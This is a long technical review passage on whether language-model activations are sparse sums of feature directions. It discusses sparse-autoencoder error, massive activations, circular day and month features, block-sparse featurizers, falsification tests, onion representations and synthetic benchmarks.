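An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, and the remaining error could consist of rare features it hasn't learned, mistakes in the features it has learned, or something that isn't a sparse sum. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate these possibilities in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear map from activations to their error vectors and called the part the map could not predict the non-linear error.

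The linear map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE. A linear function predicted the squared length of the error better, explaining 70 to 95 per cent of its variance. Features the SAE did not learn could produce both results. If their directions are mostly separate from those of the learned features, a linear map can pick out their contribution.

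In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the linear error shrank as the SAEs grew, but the non-linear error stayed roughly constant for a fixed number of active features. In other layers, the non-linear error fell somewhat. A new SAE trained on the non-linear error left 59 per cent of the variance in that error unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for one trained on the linear error. The features learned from the non-linear error were also slightly harder to interpret.

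Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sparse sum plus a dense part, which could be noise or features with a more complicated shape. On their account, the dense part mostly shows up as linear error that remains however large the SAE is. They attribute the non-linear error mostly to the SAE itself, because its directions and strengths are imperfect. They tested this interpretation by using SAE reconstructions, which are sparse sums by construction, as the activations. Noise added to these activations correlated at 0.98 with the estimated dense part, and noise added to the SAE's output correlated at 0.90 with the estimated non-linear error.

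A constant non-linear error is therefore not direct evidence of non-linear features. But poorly chosen strengths probably don't cause most of it. When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best sparse sum, the total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the non-linear error barely changed. That leaves the learned directions as a likely source. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* also found that the main obstacle was learning the dictionary, not finding the strengths. SAEs also have particular difficulty with curved features, which they may cover with many separate directions.

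One result from Engels and colleagues is weak evidence for the sparse-features model. A linear function of an activation predicts the activation's squared length almost perfectly, as it would if activations were sums of many nearly perpendicular features with steady strengths. However, the same would be true of a Gaussian cloud whose centre is far from the origin relative to its spread. Engels and colleagues also ran their error analysis on sums of about 100 random vectors from a list of 100,000, and got different results than on SAE reconstructions. Like the plateau experiments, this suggests that random, freely combined directions are a poor stand-in for real features.

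### Directions that are almost always active

The model requires k to be small, but some SAE features are active on a large share of tokens, and a single direction can account for nearly all the variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B, and found that 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers lay along the first principal component. A few extremely large values, called massive activations, cause this. They appear at certain token positions, which other tokens attend to.

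A direction this dominant makes SAEs look better than they are. If the direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about the reported unexplained share divided by 1 − w. An SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. However, for several widely used sets of SAEs, including those that Engels and colleagues studied, excluding the main direction changes the unexplained share by only a few per cent, partly because of how their developers normalise or select activations.

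The dominant direction also distorts the number of active features. In three of the models, SAEs limited to 64 active features used about 63 of them to rebuild this one direction on tokens with massive activations. These features point only partly along the direction, and their other components cancel out. SAEs trained from different random starting points used almost entirely different features for this. So an SAE can activate 64 features on a signal that has one strong direction and little else.

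The ambiguity comes from the training objective, which does not penalise an SAE with a fixed number of active features for using 63 features where one would do. When Delisle and Tan added a small penalty on the total strength of the features in GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important features that recurred between runs rose from 6 to 95 per cent, with almost no change in error. Removing the dominant direction before training had a similar effect and reduced the error on the rest of the activation by 34 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1 to 5 per cent in the other models.

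The sparse-features model still mostly holds when a few features are densely active. If one feature is active on every token and its strength varies freely, every sheet contains that feature's line, and the union is the product of this line with a smaller union in which k − 1 of the other features are active. The sheets gain a dimension, but they still cross. Delisle and Tan note that earlier work on Gemma's SAEs found densely active features in pairs that point in opposite directions along the dominant component. With non-negative strengths, such a pair can represent one direction whose strength changes sign, so it adds only one dimension to the sheets.

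A dense part spread over hundreds of dimensions would be more serious. Like noise, it would blur the sheets at every scale smaller than itself, and k would no longer be small if each of its dimensions counted as a feature. The remaining error is large enough to leave this possibility open. With 64 active features, Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs failed to explain 12 to 33 per cent of the variance outside the main direction, although they did better than PCA with 64 components. Their dictionaries had only four times as many directions as dimensions. Larger ones would probably explain more, so the error is not an estimate of the dense part.

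Nobody seems to have repeated Deng and colleagues' measurement on current models. Massive activations would make a simple repeat misleading, because the normalised loss divides by the largest strength. If every activation had one feature of strength 10 and 50 of strength 1, a perfect fit would give 6, although 51 features were active. Removing the dominant direction first would give 50, but that is beyond the range in which the measure worked on synthetic data.

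## Curved features: what flat pieces can absorb

If a network stores the day of the week as a position around a circle, the feature is curved and no single direction stands for "day". Lee and colleagues count such circles against the claim that networks represent every feature as a direction. A union of flat pieces is harder to contradict, because a flat piece with two active features can contain a whole circle.

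### Days and months on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a feature truly has more than one dimension. It calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups that either vary independently or are never active together. The latitude and longitude of place names might vary independently, so they would count as two features. Dog breeds with one direction each are never active together, so they also count as separate features. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other however it is rotated, and no straight line contains more than two of its points.

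Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The first is the smallest statistical dependence between the coordinates under any rotation, and the second is the largest share of points that any narrow straight band contains. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second.

To find candidates, Engels and colleagues sorted the directions of a GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity and reconstructed the activations from one cluster at a time. The clusters for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two scores combined, and each formed a circle in the right order. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component corresponded to intensity and set the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone. They found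 few other interpretable examples and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

They then tested whether models use the circles to solve problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. In each activation, the researchers replaced the position on the circle with that of another day or month and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer corresponded to the point's angle.

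These interventions show that later layers use the plane, but they don't rule out seven separate day directions. A network that took the inner product with each direction and chose the largest would also give answers that follow the angle. Intermediate times are more informative. In Mistral, the activations for "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" moved along the circle towards Sunday and Tuesday, but a strong Monday feature plus a weak Sunday feature would also produce a point between those two days.

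Engels and colleagues call the circles linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and they don't present their result as a refutation of linear features. Under their revised hypothesis, each activation is a sum of a few low-dimensional irreducible features in nearly perpendicular subspaces. They describe this as a stricter version of the original hypothesis, because any multi-dimensional feature is also a sum of one-dimensional ones.

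### Fitting a circle with straight directions

Suppose the sparse-features model approximates a circle of radius 1 using N evenly spaced directions in the circle's plane, with non-negative strengths and one direction active at a time. The worst-fitting points lie halfway between neighbouring directions, at an angle of π/N from each. The best multiple of either direction misses such a point by sin(π/N).

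| Directions (N) | Angle between neighbours | Worst error | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 51° | 0.43 | 6.5% |
| 25 | 14° | 0.13 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 3.6° | 0.03 | 0.03% |

If two directions can be active together, three directions 120 degrees apart are enough to reduce the error to zero, as in the colour example, because each neighbouring pair can produce every point in the sector between them. If strengths can also be negative, two perpendicular directions are enough, with strengths cos θ and sin θ at angle θ.

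A circle fits inside a two-dimensional sheet, so it contradicts only the further claim that feature strengths vary independently and fill the sheet. On the circle, the squares of the two strengths add up to 1, so the local dimension is 1 even though two features are active. If the radius also varies, the points fill a ring and the local dimension is 2. The cone that Engels and colleagues describe has three active features and a local dimension of 2.

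More generally, k active features limit the local dimension to at most k, but it can be lower. Curvature within a sheet appears as dependence among the strengths. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, writes every curved concept in this form:

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + … + u_m f_m(z).

Here z is the value of the concept (a year, for example), the u's are fixed directions, and the f's are functions of z that give the strength of each direction. Modell proves that these functions can be found one at a time. Each is the function of z that a linear readout of the activation predicts best, among functions uncorrelated with those already found.

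Modell applied this to Llama 2-7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The curve for release dates bent through several dimensions, although a date is a single number. When Modell rotated the first five functions so that each was close to zero over most of the range, they roughly separated the decades, so the curve can be described either by smooth functions or by something close to a set of decade detectors. Adding vectors that traced the curve changed the years the model gave for famous works, which shows that the curve affects the output.

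A curve can bend through many dimensions, and representing it exactly takes at least that many active features. If it needs more than the k features that can be active at once, the dictionary can still approximate it by using different directions for different stretches, but the dictionary has to grow. For a circle with one active direction, keeping the worst error below ε takes about π/ε directions. For an m-dimensional sphere, the number grows roughly as (1/ε)ᵐ. Any test must therefore limit the dictionary's size.

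Covering a curve in this way also makes it harder to identify the active features. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark drops to 3, and activations with two or more active features may no longer have a unique active set. With 100 directions around a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.998, so a tiny error can change which one is active.

Dependence among feature strengths can also produce a cusp. Two features with strengths t² and t³ trace the cusp y² = x³ inside a single flat sheet, whereas completely filled sheets cannot form one. A cusp in the data would therefore contradict the claim that activations fill the sheets, but not the weaker claim that every activation lies on a sheet.

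### Capturing or tiling a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, make curved features part of the model from the start. In their additive mixture of manifolds, each activation is

x = Σ mᵢ, summed over i in S,

where S is a small set of active concepts and mᵢ is a point on the manifold for concept i. If every manifold is a ray, this is the sparse-features model. If the manifolds are curved but each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, the sum still lies on a flat sheet, whose dimension is at most the total for the active concepts.

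An SAE can represent such a manifold in two main ways. In what Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a small, fixed group of directions spans the manifold's subspace and is active at every point on it. In tiling, different directions cover different regions. Bhalla and colleagues divide tiling into shattering, where distant regions share almost no active directions, and dilution, where the active sets overlap but no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

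They also prove that an ideal sparse decoder captures the manifold if the reconstruction error is small, the dictionary contains k directions that span the manifold's subspace, and no two directions in the dictionary have an absolute cosine similarity of 1/(2k − 1) or more. For a circle, k = 2 and the limit is 1/3. Seven evenly spaced directions exceed this limit because neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.62. The theorem assumes an ideal decoder, whereas an SAE uses a single-step encoder.

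Bhalla and colleagues tested trained SAEs on sparse sums built from 48 known manifolds in 128 dimensions. The manifolds were of eight types, including circles, spheres, doughnuts, helices and straight segments. SAEs with few active directions shattered the manifolds. Capture was best at about four active directions, and more led to dilution. How an SAE represents a curve therefore depends partly on how many active directions researchers allow, even when the data stay the same.

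They then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 directions, and analysed only those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. For each concept they studied, such as colour, temperature, age, day or year, they added SAE directions one at a time, choosing the most useful remaining one at each step. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of directions exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold spans, which is a sign of dilution. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives an example from the temperature curve, where one direction responds to cold weather at one end and a different direction responds to extreme heat at the other.

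This is good evidence that SAEs describe curves inefficiently, but it doesn't show that the network itself needs so many directions. Delisle and Tan found that SAEs with a fixed number of active features can use many more than they need. Bhalla and colleagues also compared different SAEs and found that their individual directions matched poorly, but their coordinates along a given manifold agreed well. We would expect this if many sparse descriptions fit the same shape.

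Some apparent tiling may also be composition. Most SAEs learned some directions for calendar years that respond to the final digit, and so become active every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. A year can then be represented as the sum of a digit feature and a decade feature. Ten digit directions and 20 decade directions would cover 200 years, whereas one direction per year would require 200.

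### How curves use up a dictionary

Tiling can leave an SAE with too few directions for other features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath treat training as choosing how to divide N directions among features. They assume that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that giving a feature n directions leaves a loss proportional to n^−β. When β is small, finer tiling keeps reducing the loss by small amounts.

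If β is larger than α, the number of features that the SAE finds grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), because common curved features absorb a growing share of the directions. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million directions found just 3 million features, even though only the most common feature was curved.

Tiling a curve with many directions can lower the loss even when a few directions already reproduce the curve exactly. Reconstructing a point on a circle of radius 1 from two perpendicular axes takes a total strength of |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which averages 1.27, while a single well-aligned direction takes only about 1. A penalty on total strength therefore favours many directions over two axes. Michaud and colleagues saw this in training, where the loss of SAEs on a circle kept falling as the number of directions grew into the dozens. On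 hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 directions, with β at about 0.05.

When the points' distance from the centre also varied, the loss instead stopped improving at about two directions per dimension, one for each sign. The encoder may explain the difference, because an SAE unit needs a threshold to respond only on a short arc, and the same threshold gives a different arc at a different radius. GPT-2's circles do vary in radius, so this milder case may be the realistic one, but Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

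Their estimate of α doesn't settle whether the harmful case arises. In SAEs for Gemma 2, the frequency of the learned directions fell with rank at slopes between −0.57 and −0.74, from which they infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is −(1 + α), so α would be negative and the harmful case could not arise. Also, the frequencies of learned directions may differ from those of the underlying features.

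The arrangement of the learned directions is more informative. Few directions in the Gemma SAEs had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. Neighbours are that similar when about 25 directions are evenly spaced around a circle, so very fine tiling is probably uncommon in these SAEs. This threshold would miss coarser tiling of the kind found in Llama.

Curvature may still affect how well SAEs perform from layer to layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 150 synthetic manifolds with independently varied dimension and curvature. Dimension determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature determined how much error remained at the largest size. In six layers of Gemma models, the estimated minimum errors followed the same geometric order. Six layers is a small sample, and the error remaining at the largest trained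 size could still shrink with a larger dictionary or more active features.

### Why months might form a circle

A circle of months can also arise without a curved feature. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress and reconstruct lists of which words occur in a passage of Wikipedia. The vocabulary had 10,000 words, more than the network had dimensions. Each word was either present or absent and had one fixed direction, so the compressed vectors were by construction sparse sums of these directions.

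With 1,000 dimensions, the twelve month directions still formed a circle in their first two principal components. The circle comes from co-occurrence, since January appears with December and February more often than with August. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features were mostly independent, so interference was an error to avoid. Interference can help when features occur together. For example, the presence of "December" contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancel out.

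The number of dimensions also affects whether features form a curve. As Prieto and colleagues added dimensions, the month directions became perpendicular and their circle disappeared, while Roman numerals stayed in order for longer. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, encouraged the circular and ordered arrangements because they require smaller weights.

This changes how to interpret the circle of weekdays that Mendel discussed. At least in a network trained to reconstruct word lists, superposition combined with cyclic co-occurrence and a shortage of dimensions predicts the circle, though superposition alone does not. Language models are trained on a different task, so for them this explanation is plausible but not established.

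Other circles can't come from co-occurrence. Networks trained on modular addition, arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, place numbers on circles even when no pair of numbers occurs together more often than any other. Prieto and colleagues attribute these circles to what they call value-coding features, continuous quantities needed for the calculation, such as a sine and a cosine. In one such network, keeping only the directions for these values preserved 94 per cent accuracy, while removing them left 3 per cent.

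This distinction suggests checking both whether co-occurrence could explain a circle and whether the model uses it. GPT-2 has circles for days and months but solved only 8 of 49 weekday problems and 10 of 144 month problems, about as many as it would by guessing. Co-occurrence could therefore explain its circles. In Mistral and Llama, the interventions suggest that the model also uses the circle to calculate, whatever first produced it. The sparse-features model can describe both kinds of circle. It can use one direction per month for a circle explained by co-occurrence, and two directions whose strengths depend on each other for a circle used in calculation.

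### Blocks instead of single directions

If two directions are always used together, it may be simpler to treat their plane as the unit. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) does this with block-sparse featurizers, which are SAEs that group their directions into blocks. For each activation, the method keeps the few blocks with the largest overall strength and lets the strengths inside them take any value, including negative ones. The method still represents each activation as a sparse sum, but it doesn't assume that each feature has a single direction.

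Although the block model claims less about meaning, it makes a stronger claim about shape because it permits fewer sheets. In the earlier example with 16,384 directions and 64 active at a time, specifying an active set takes 600 bits. Grouping the same directions into 4,096 blocks of four, with 16 active, reduces this to 148 bits. Fel and colleagues included this saving in a wider comparison of how many bits each method needs to describe activations from DINOv3, a vision model. Blocks needed fewer bits than single directions, and blocks of two to four dimensions needed the fewest.

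Fel and colleagues first tested the method on sums of known manifolds. Their three versions recovered individual manifolds with an average R² of 0.93 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.53 for an ordinary SAE. The regional model of Shafran and colleagues scored 0.38 because it assigns each activation to one region rather than treating it as a sum of several parts. When Fel and colleagues added the regions' contributions together, the score rose to 0.88. These results show that an ordinary SAE can fail to isolate features even when every activation lies on a low-dimensional sheet. They don't show that language-model activations are sums, because the test data were built that way.

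Blocks also let us check whether the data fill a sheet. In Fel, Kowal and Byun's *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, the points within a DINOv3 block rarely form a line and usually form a dense, connected cloud. One block covers different parts of an arch, with a smooth transition from base to top. If the points in such a block formed a thin curve instead, their strengths would depend strongly on one another.

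Counting a block's dimensions is harder. Fel and colleagues used the stable rank, the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. Weaker dimensions add little to this measure. It averaged about 3 in DINOv3, even when blocks had 16 dimensions available. In InceptionV1, an older vision model, one block represented the orientation of curved lines as a closed loop. Three planes held 59, 18 and 12 per cent of its variance. If each plane's variance is split evenly between its two dimensions, the stable rank is about 3.4, although the loop spans at least six dimensions.

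*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) reports less favourable results from an independent test. The test used 128 synthetic features, half straight and half curved, with four active in each sample. Blocks recovered the features with an average R² of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for single SAE directions. Grouping the SAE's directions after training raised its score to as much as 0.65. When features tended to occur together, the best grouping method fell to 0.59, while the blocks stayed at 0.77.

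Some features were also split between two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. The two blocks usually covered nearly perpendicular parts of the feature rather than different stretches of the curve. Every feature fitted into one block in at least one of ten training runs, so the splits came from training, not from the features' shapes. A selection rule that made overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77 to 90 per cent.

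The opposite error also occurred, with up to three straight features sharing one three-dimensional block. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried to fix this by using blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but training didn't match them to features with the same number of dimensions. The size of a learned block therefore doesn't yet reliably show how many dimensions a feature has. The evidence for language models is also limited, since Fel and colleagues' estimate of two to four dimensions comes from images, and they doubt that block sparsity suits every kind of model.

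## Which findings would contradict the model

Findings can contradict the sparse-features model only after researchers fix the dictionary size n, the number of active features k and the error they will accept. Even then, a defender can often explain away a contrary finding by adding directions or redefining a feature.

### What a limited dictionary cannot fit

Without such limits, a good fit is little evidence for the model, as a result from data compression shows. *Lossy Compression via Sparse Linear Regression* (Venkataramanan, Joseph and Tatikonda, 2012) approximates vectors by equally weighted sums of a few columns of a random matrix. It proves that, for long enough vectors, a matrix designed for Gaussian noise works equally well for any ergodic source (one whose long-run averages settle down) whose variance is no greater than the noise's. To capture 90 per cent of the variance in 768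 dimensions, the paper's formulas give about 24 active directions out of roughly 2 × 10¹⁷. A representation this sparse would fit noise as well as it fits language.

With n = 16,384 features and k = 64 active at once, the model can fail, because its descriptions are too short to capture 90 per cent of the variance in activations that have no structure. Specifying which features are active takes 600 bits, and recording each of the 64 strengths to 4 bits adds 256, for a total of 856. If the activations followed a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in all 768 dimensions, rate-distortion theory implies that any code capturing 90 per cent of the variance would need at least ½ log₂(1/0.1) = 1.66 bits per dimension, or 1,276 in all. That is 420 bits more than the sparse description uses, and even a perfect 856-bit code would leave 21 per cent of the variance unexplained.

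The choice of 4 bits makes little difference. Fletcher, Rangan and colleagues (2006), in *Denoising by Sparse Approximation*, derived a limit that holds even if the strengths have unlimited precision. For the same kind of Gaussian data, the best k-sparse sum leaves on average at least this share of the variance unexplained:

(1 − k/d) · J^(−2/(d−k)) · (k/d)^(k/(d−k)),

where J is the number of active sets. Here this comes to 22 per cent for any dictionary of 16,384 directions. Extra precision only improves the position within a 64-dimensional sheet, and most of the error lies outside it.

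If activations were this structureless, the model therefore could not explain 90 per cent of the variance within the limits set on k and n. Raising k to about 102, or n to about 1.4 million, would lower the minimum unexplained share to 10 per cent, so the bound would no longer rule out such a fit. Grouping the directions into blocks of four, with 16 blocks active, restricts the possible combinations and raises the minimum to 54 per cent.

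The calculation also assumes that researchers measure the error on new activations, since a dictionary could store 16,384 training activations exactly, one per direction. The least realistic assumption is equal variance, because real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. The bound would not apply even to a Gaussian cloud spread evenly over only 500 of the 768 dimensions. A fairer comparison would use a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations, but even then a good sparse fit would only rule out that Gaussian. Lee and colleagues raise the same problem with statistical tests of linear representation, where rejecting a Gaussian distribution provides little evidence about whether features are directions.

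### Dimension, curvature and singular points

Tests of shape can reveal more specific failures, but some geometric measurements can't contradict the model's equation because they depend on the choice of coordinates. If researchers multiply every activation by an invertible matrix A, each feature direction wᵢ becomes Awᵢ, while the feature strengths, and therefore the sparsity, stay the same. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that such changes preserve the dimensions of subspaces and how they intersect, but not angles or lengths. A high cosine similarity between two feature directions therefore violates only an added requirement that directions be nearly perpendicular.

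A local dimension above k would contradict the equation itself. Growth curves are a poor way to look for this, because samples rarely share a sheet. It would be better to collect a few hundred activations with the same active features at different strengths, for example by making small changes to one sentence. With k = 64, these activations should span at most 64 dimensions once researchers subtract any constant offset. The model fails if they span clearly more and noise is too weak to explain the excess. However, the changes in wording might have activated other features and so mixed several sheets. Ruling this out would require a reliable way to identify the active features, which SAEs don't yet provide.

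Curvature counts against the model only within a single sheet, so the test needs many activations closer together than the distance to the next sheet, which is roughly the strength of the weakest active feature. On a curved surface, the points' distance from the best-fitting flat piece grows with the square of the neighborhood's radius. Halving the radius should cut that distance to about a quarter, whereas noise would leave it unchanged. Flat sheets can't explain this pattern if the points also bend out of every k-dimensional subspace, though they are compatible with bending within k dimensions, like that of the weekday circle. The model could then be defended only by proposing an even weaker feature, with a sheet closer than the radius tested.

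A cusp, confirmed with many activations close to its tip, would rule out only the version of the model in which activations completely fill each sheet, because two feature strengths that depend on each other can trace a cusp within a sheet. An isolated singular point is easier to check, because a crossing should continue along a ray from the offset. Researchers could select activations with the same features but different overall strength and look for the crossing at each length. Finding it at only one length would contradict the claim that strengths vary freely, but not a version in which each feature has a nearly fixed strength. The test must use activations before they are rescaled to a standard length, because rescaling can itself isolate a singular point.

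### Directions that are not shared or not fixed

All the tests so far would also apply to a collection of unrelated subspaces. It would be evidence against a single dictionary if related regions, such as those that Shafran and colleagues fitted, shared no more directions than random subspaces do.

A defender of the model could respond that each region has its own context features, but n limits how many regions this can explain. If 8,000 regions had 10 directions each and shared none, they would need 80,000 in total, while a dictionary of 16,384 has enough for only 1,638 such regions. The same finding would therefore contradict a model with n = 16,384 but not one with n = 100,000.

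A feature's direction might also change with context. Researchers can test this by writing pairs of sentences that differ in one property, such as "he" versus "she", in many contexts and subtracting one activation from the other in each pair. Under the model, each difference is a multiple of one fixed direction, plus contributions from any other features that the swap affects. If a probe reliably detects the property within each context but the differences from different contexts span many dimensions, that would be evidence against the model.

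The obvious defence here is that the researchers chose the wrong feature. This was correct in a case that Lee and colleagues describe. Probes on a network trained on records of the board game Othello distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99 per cent accuracy. The direction for "mine" stayed the same while the direction for "black" changed with every turn. Such a redefinition is convincing if it also works in new contexts, because a model that allowed a separate feature for every context could fit any result.

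### Feature values that do not add up

The model also requires contributions to add. If property A and property B each contribute a fixed vector, the activations for neither, A alone, B alone and both form a parallelogram:

x(both) − x(A) − x(B) + x(neither) = 0.

Four matched sentences are enough for one such test, although many sets are better because of noise. A remainder along the directions of A or B doesn't contradict the model, because one property may change the strength of the other. A large remainder in another direction would count against the model unless "A and B together" is itself a feature. Some pairs can have their own feature, but not all of them can, because just 182 properties form 16,471 pairs, more than a dictionary of 16,384 directions can hold.

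In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that is harder to classify. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single state vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from a set of 30. In the smallest networks, each token seemed to have the same direction wherever it occurred, and the size of its contribution to the state vector marked its position.

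Suppose the first three positions have sizes 1, 1/2 and 1/4. The sequence "b c c" then gives "b" a strength of 1 and "c" a strength of 3/4. To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the token with the largest strength, subtracts that position's size and continues with the remainder. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to read the next.

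The test was to change tokens in the stored sequence and check whether the network repeated the changed version. Three methods were used to make the change. The first replaced the contents of a subspace assigned to each position, and the second did the same with a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The third added the difference between the new and old tokens' directions, scaled for the position.

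| Dimensions of the state | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scaled token directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The success of the third method alone doesn't establish an onion, because the method also worked in large networks that had a separate subspace for each position. The failure of the other two methods in small networks is more informative. Small size alone doesn't explain that failure, because the subspace search succeeded in equally small networks that didn't receive their own previous outputs.

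The onion is still consistent with the geometry of the sparse-features model. Each state is approximately a sum of at most nine token directions out of 30, so it lies near a flat sheet. If the scaling differs between coordinates, as the third method allows, 270 directions are enough, one for each token in each position. The problem is how to interpret the strengths. In the example, the strength of 3/4 for "c" records two positions at once, and "c in second place" shares a direction with "c in third place".

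Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation, where activations are sums of feature directions, from linear access, where a fixed linear probe can read each feature. If every token in every position counts as a feature, a simple onion has linear representation but not linear access, because the nine directions for one token are parallel. These parallel directions also lower the spark to 2, so an activation no longer determines its feature strengths. A defender of the model can keep the union of flat pieces, but has to give up either unique strengths or the idea that each strength measures one property.

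To find an onion representation in a language model, researchers would look for information that linear probes and sparse decoding both miss but that a decoder recovers by repeatedly subtracting the largest contribution. They would then change that information and check the output. Csordás and colleagues suspect that onion representations could form in transformers, where many features must fit into limited space, but they tested only one kind of recurrent network on one simple task.

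Numerical precision also limits how many layers an onion can have. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a vector with a finite number of dimensions can store any number of messages if its precision is unlimited. Anyone arguing that a code of this kind holds too much information therefore has to specify the precision, just as they have to specify the error when giving the bit count.

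### Controls with known features

Many of these tests could fail even when the model is true. For example, sparse sums that form only isolated points have dimension zero, but their estimated dimension can exceed 100. Each test therefore needs a control made of synthetic sparse sums that match the real activations in dimension, covariance and sample size. If the control also fails, a failure on real activations is not evidence against the model. A second control without sparse structure, such as a Gaussian cloud or a set of smooth clusters, shows whether passing the test is evidence for the model.

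*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a good starting point for the control. Its standard data set has 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. The lengths of the activations match those in one layer of Pythia-160M. Most of the features belong to hierarchies such as animal, dog and golden retriever, where a specific feature can be active only if the more general one is. Features with the same parent exclude each other, and other features tend to occur together. The control therefore restricts which features can combine, unlike the random sums in earlier experiments.

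Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE on these data, each with 4,096 directions. The best SAE identified when features were active with an F1 score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect, while ordinary linear probes scored 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. Linear probes failed in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* but succeeded here, which shows how much a result can depend on the details of the synthetic data.

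A poor sparse autoencoder (SAE) is weak evidence against sparse features, and a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the learned directions are correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested a matching pursuit SAE, which chooses its directions one after another. As they packed the same features into fewer dimensions, this SAE explained more of the variance but recovered the true features less well, because it used accidental overlaps between directions to improve the fit.

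The standard data would need changes before they could test for singular points. The strengths of active features average between 4 and 5 and typically vary by only about 0.5, so they rarely come close to zero, where the sheets meet, although the software allows a wider spread. The data also contain no curved features, and nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated. A convincing test would have to distinguish sparse data from the other controls across a range of plausible settings.

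### What the model leaves open

Mendel argues that the arrangement of feature directions can also carry information that the model doesn't explain, and gives the example of the days of the week, which form a circle. An activation space rebuilt from a perfect description of its features, but with nearly perpendicular directions chosen at random, would lose that circle and the tendency of related features to lie close together. A full list of the original directions would restore this structure, but wouldn't explain why the features are arranged that way.

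This is a gap in the model rather than a contradiction. The equation allows even more freedom than Mendel's example suggests. Garg and colleagues show that features can be linearly accessible even when their directions are highly correlated, as long as each feature's probe is nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions.

The ordered arrangement of weekdays contradicts a stronger claim, that only the total interference matters and not which features overlap. Researchers can drop that claim and still model activations as sparse sums of features. They could then explain the order separately, for example by the tendency of neighbouring months to occur together.

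Mendel also considers that a different theory might replace superposition altogether. In a space that places sentences by similarity of meaning, sentences about blue things would form one cluster and sentences about boats another, with blue boats in both. An SAE might learn a direction for "blue" and one for "boat", even though the space wasn't built from either feature. The parallelogram test could help distinguish the two accounts, because in a sparse sum "blue" adds a vector in the same direction to a boat as to a car, which similarity of meaning alone doesn't require.
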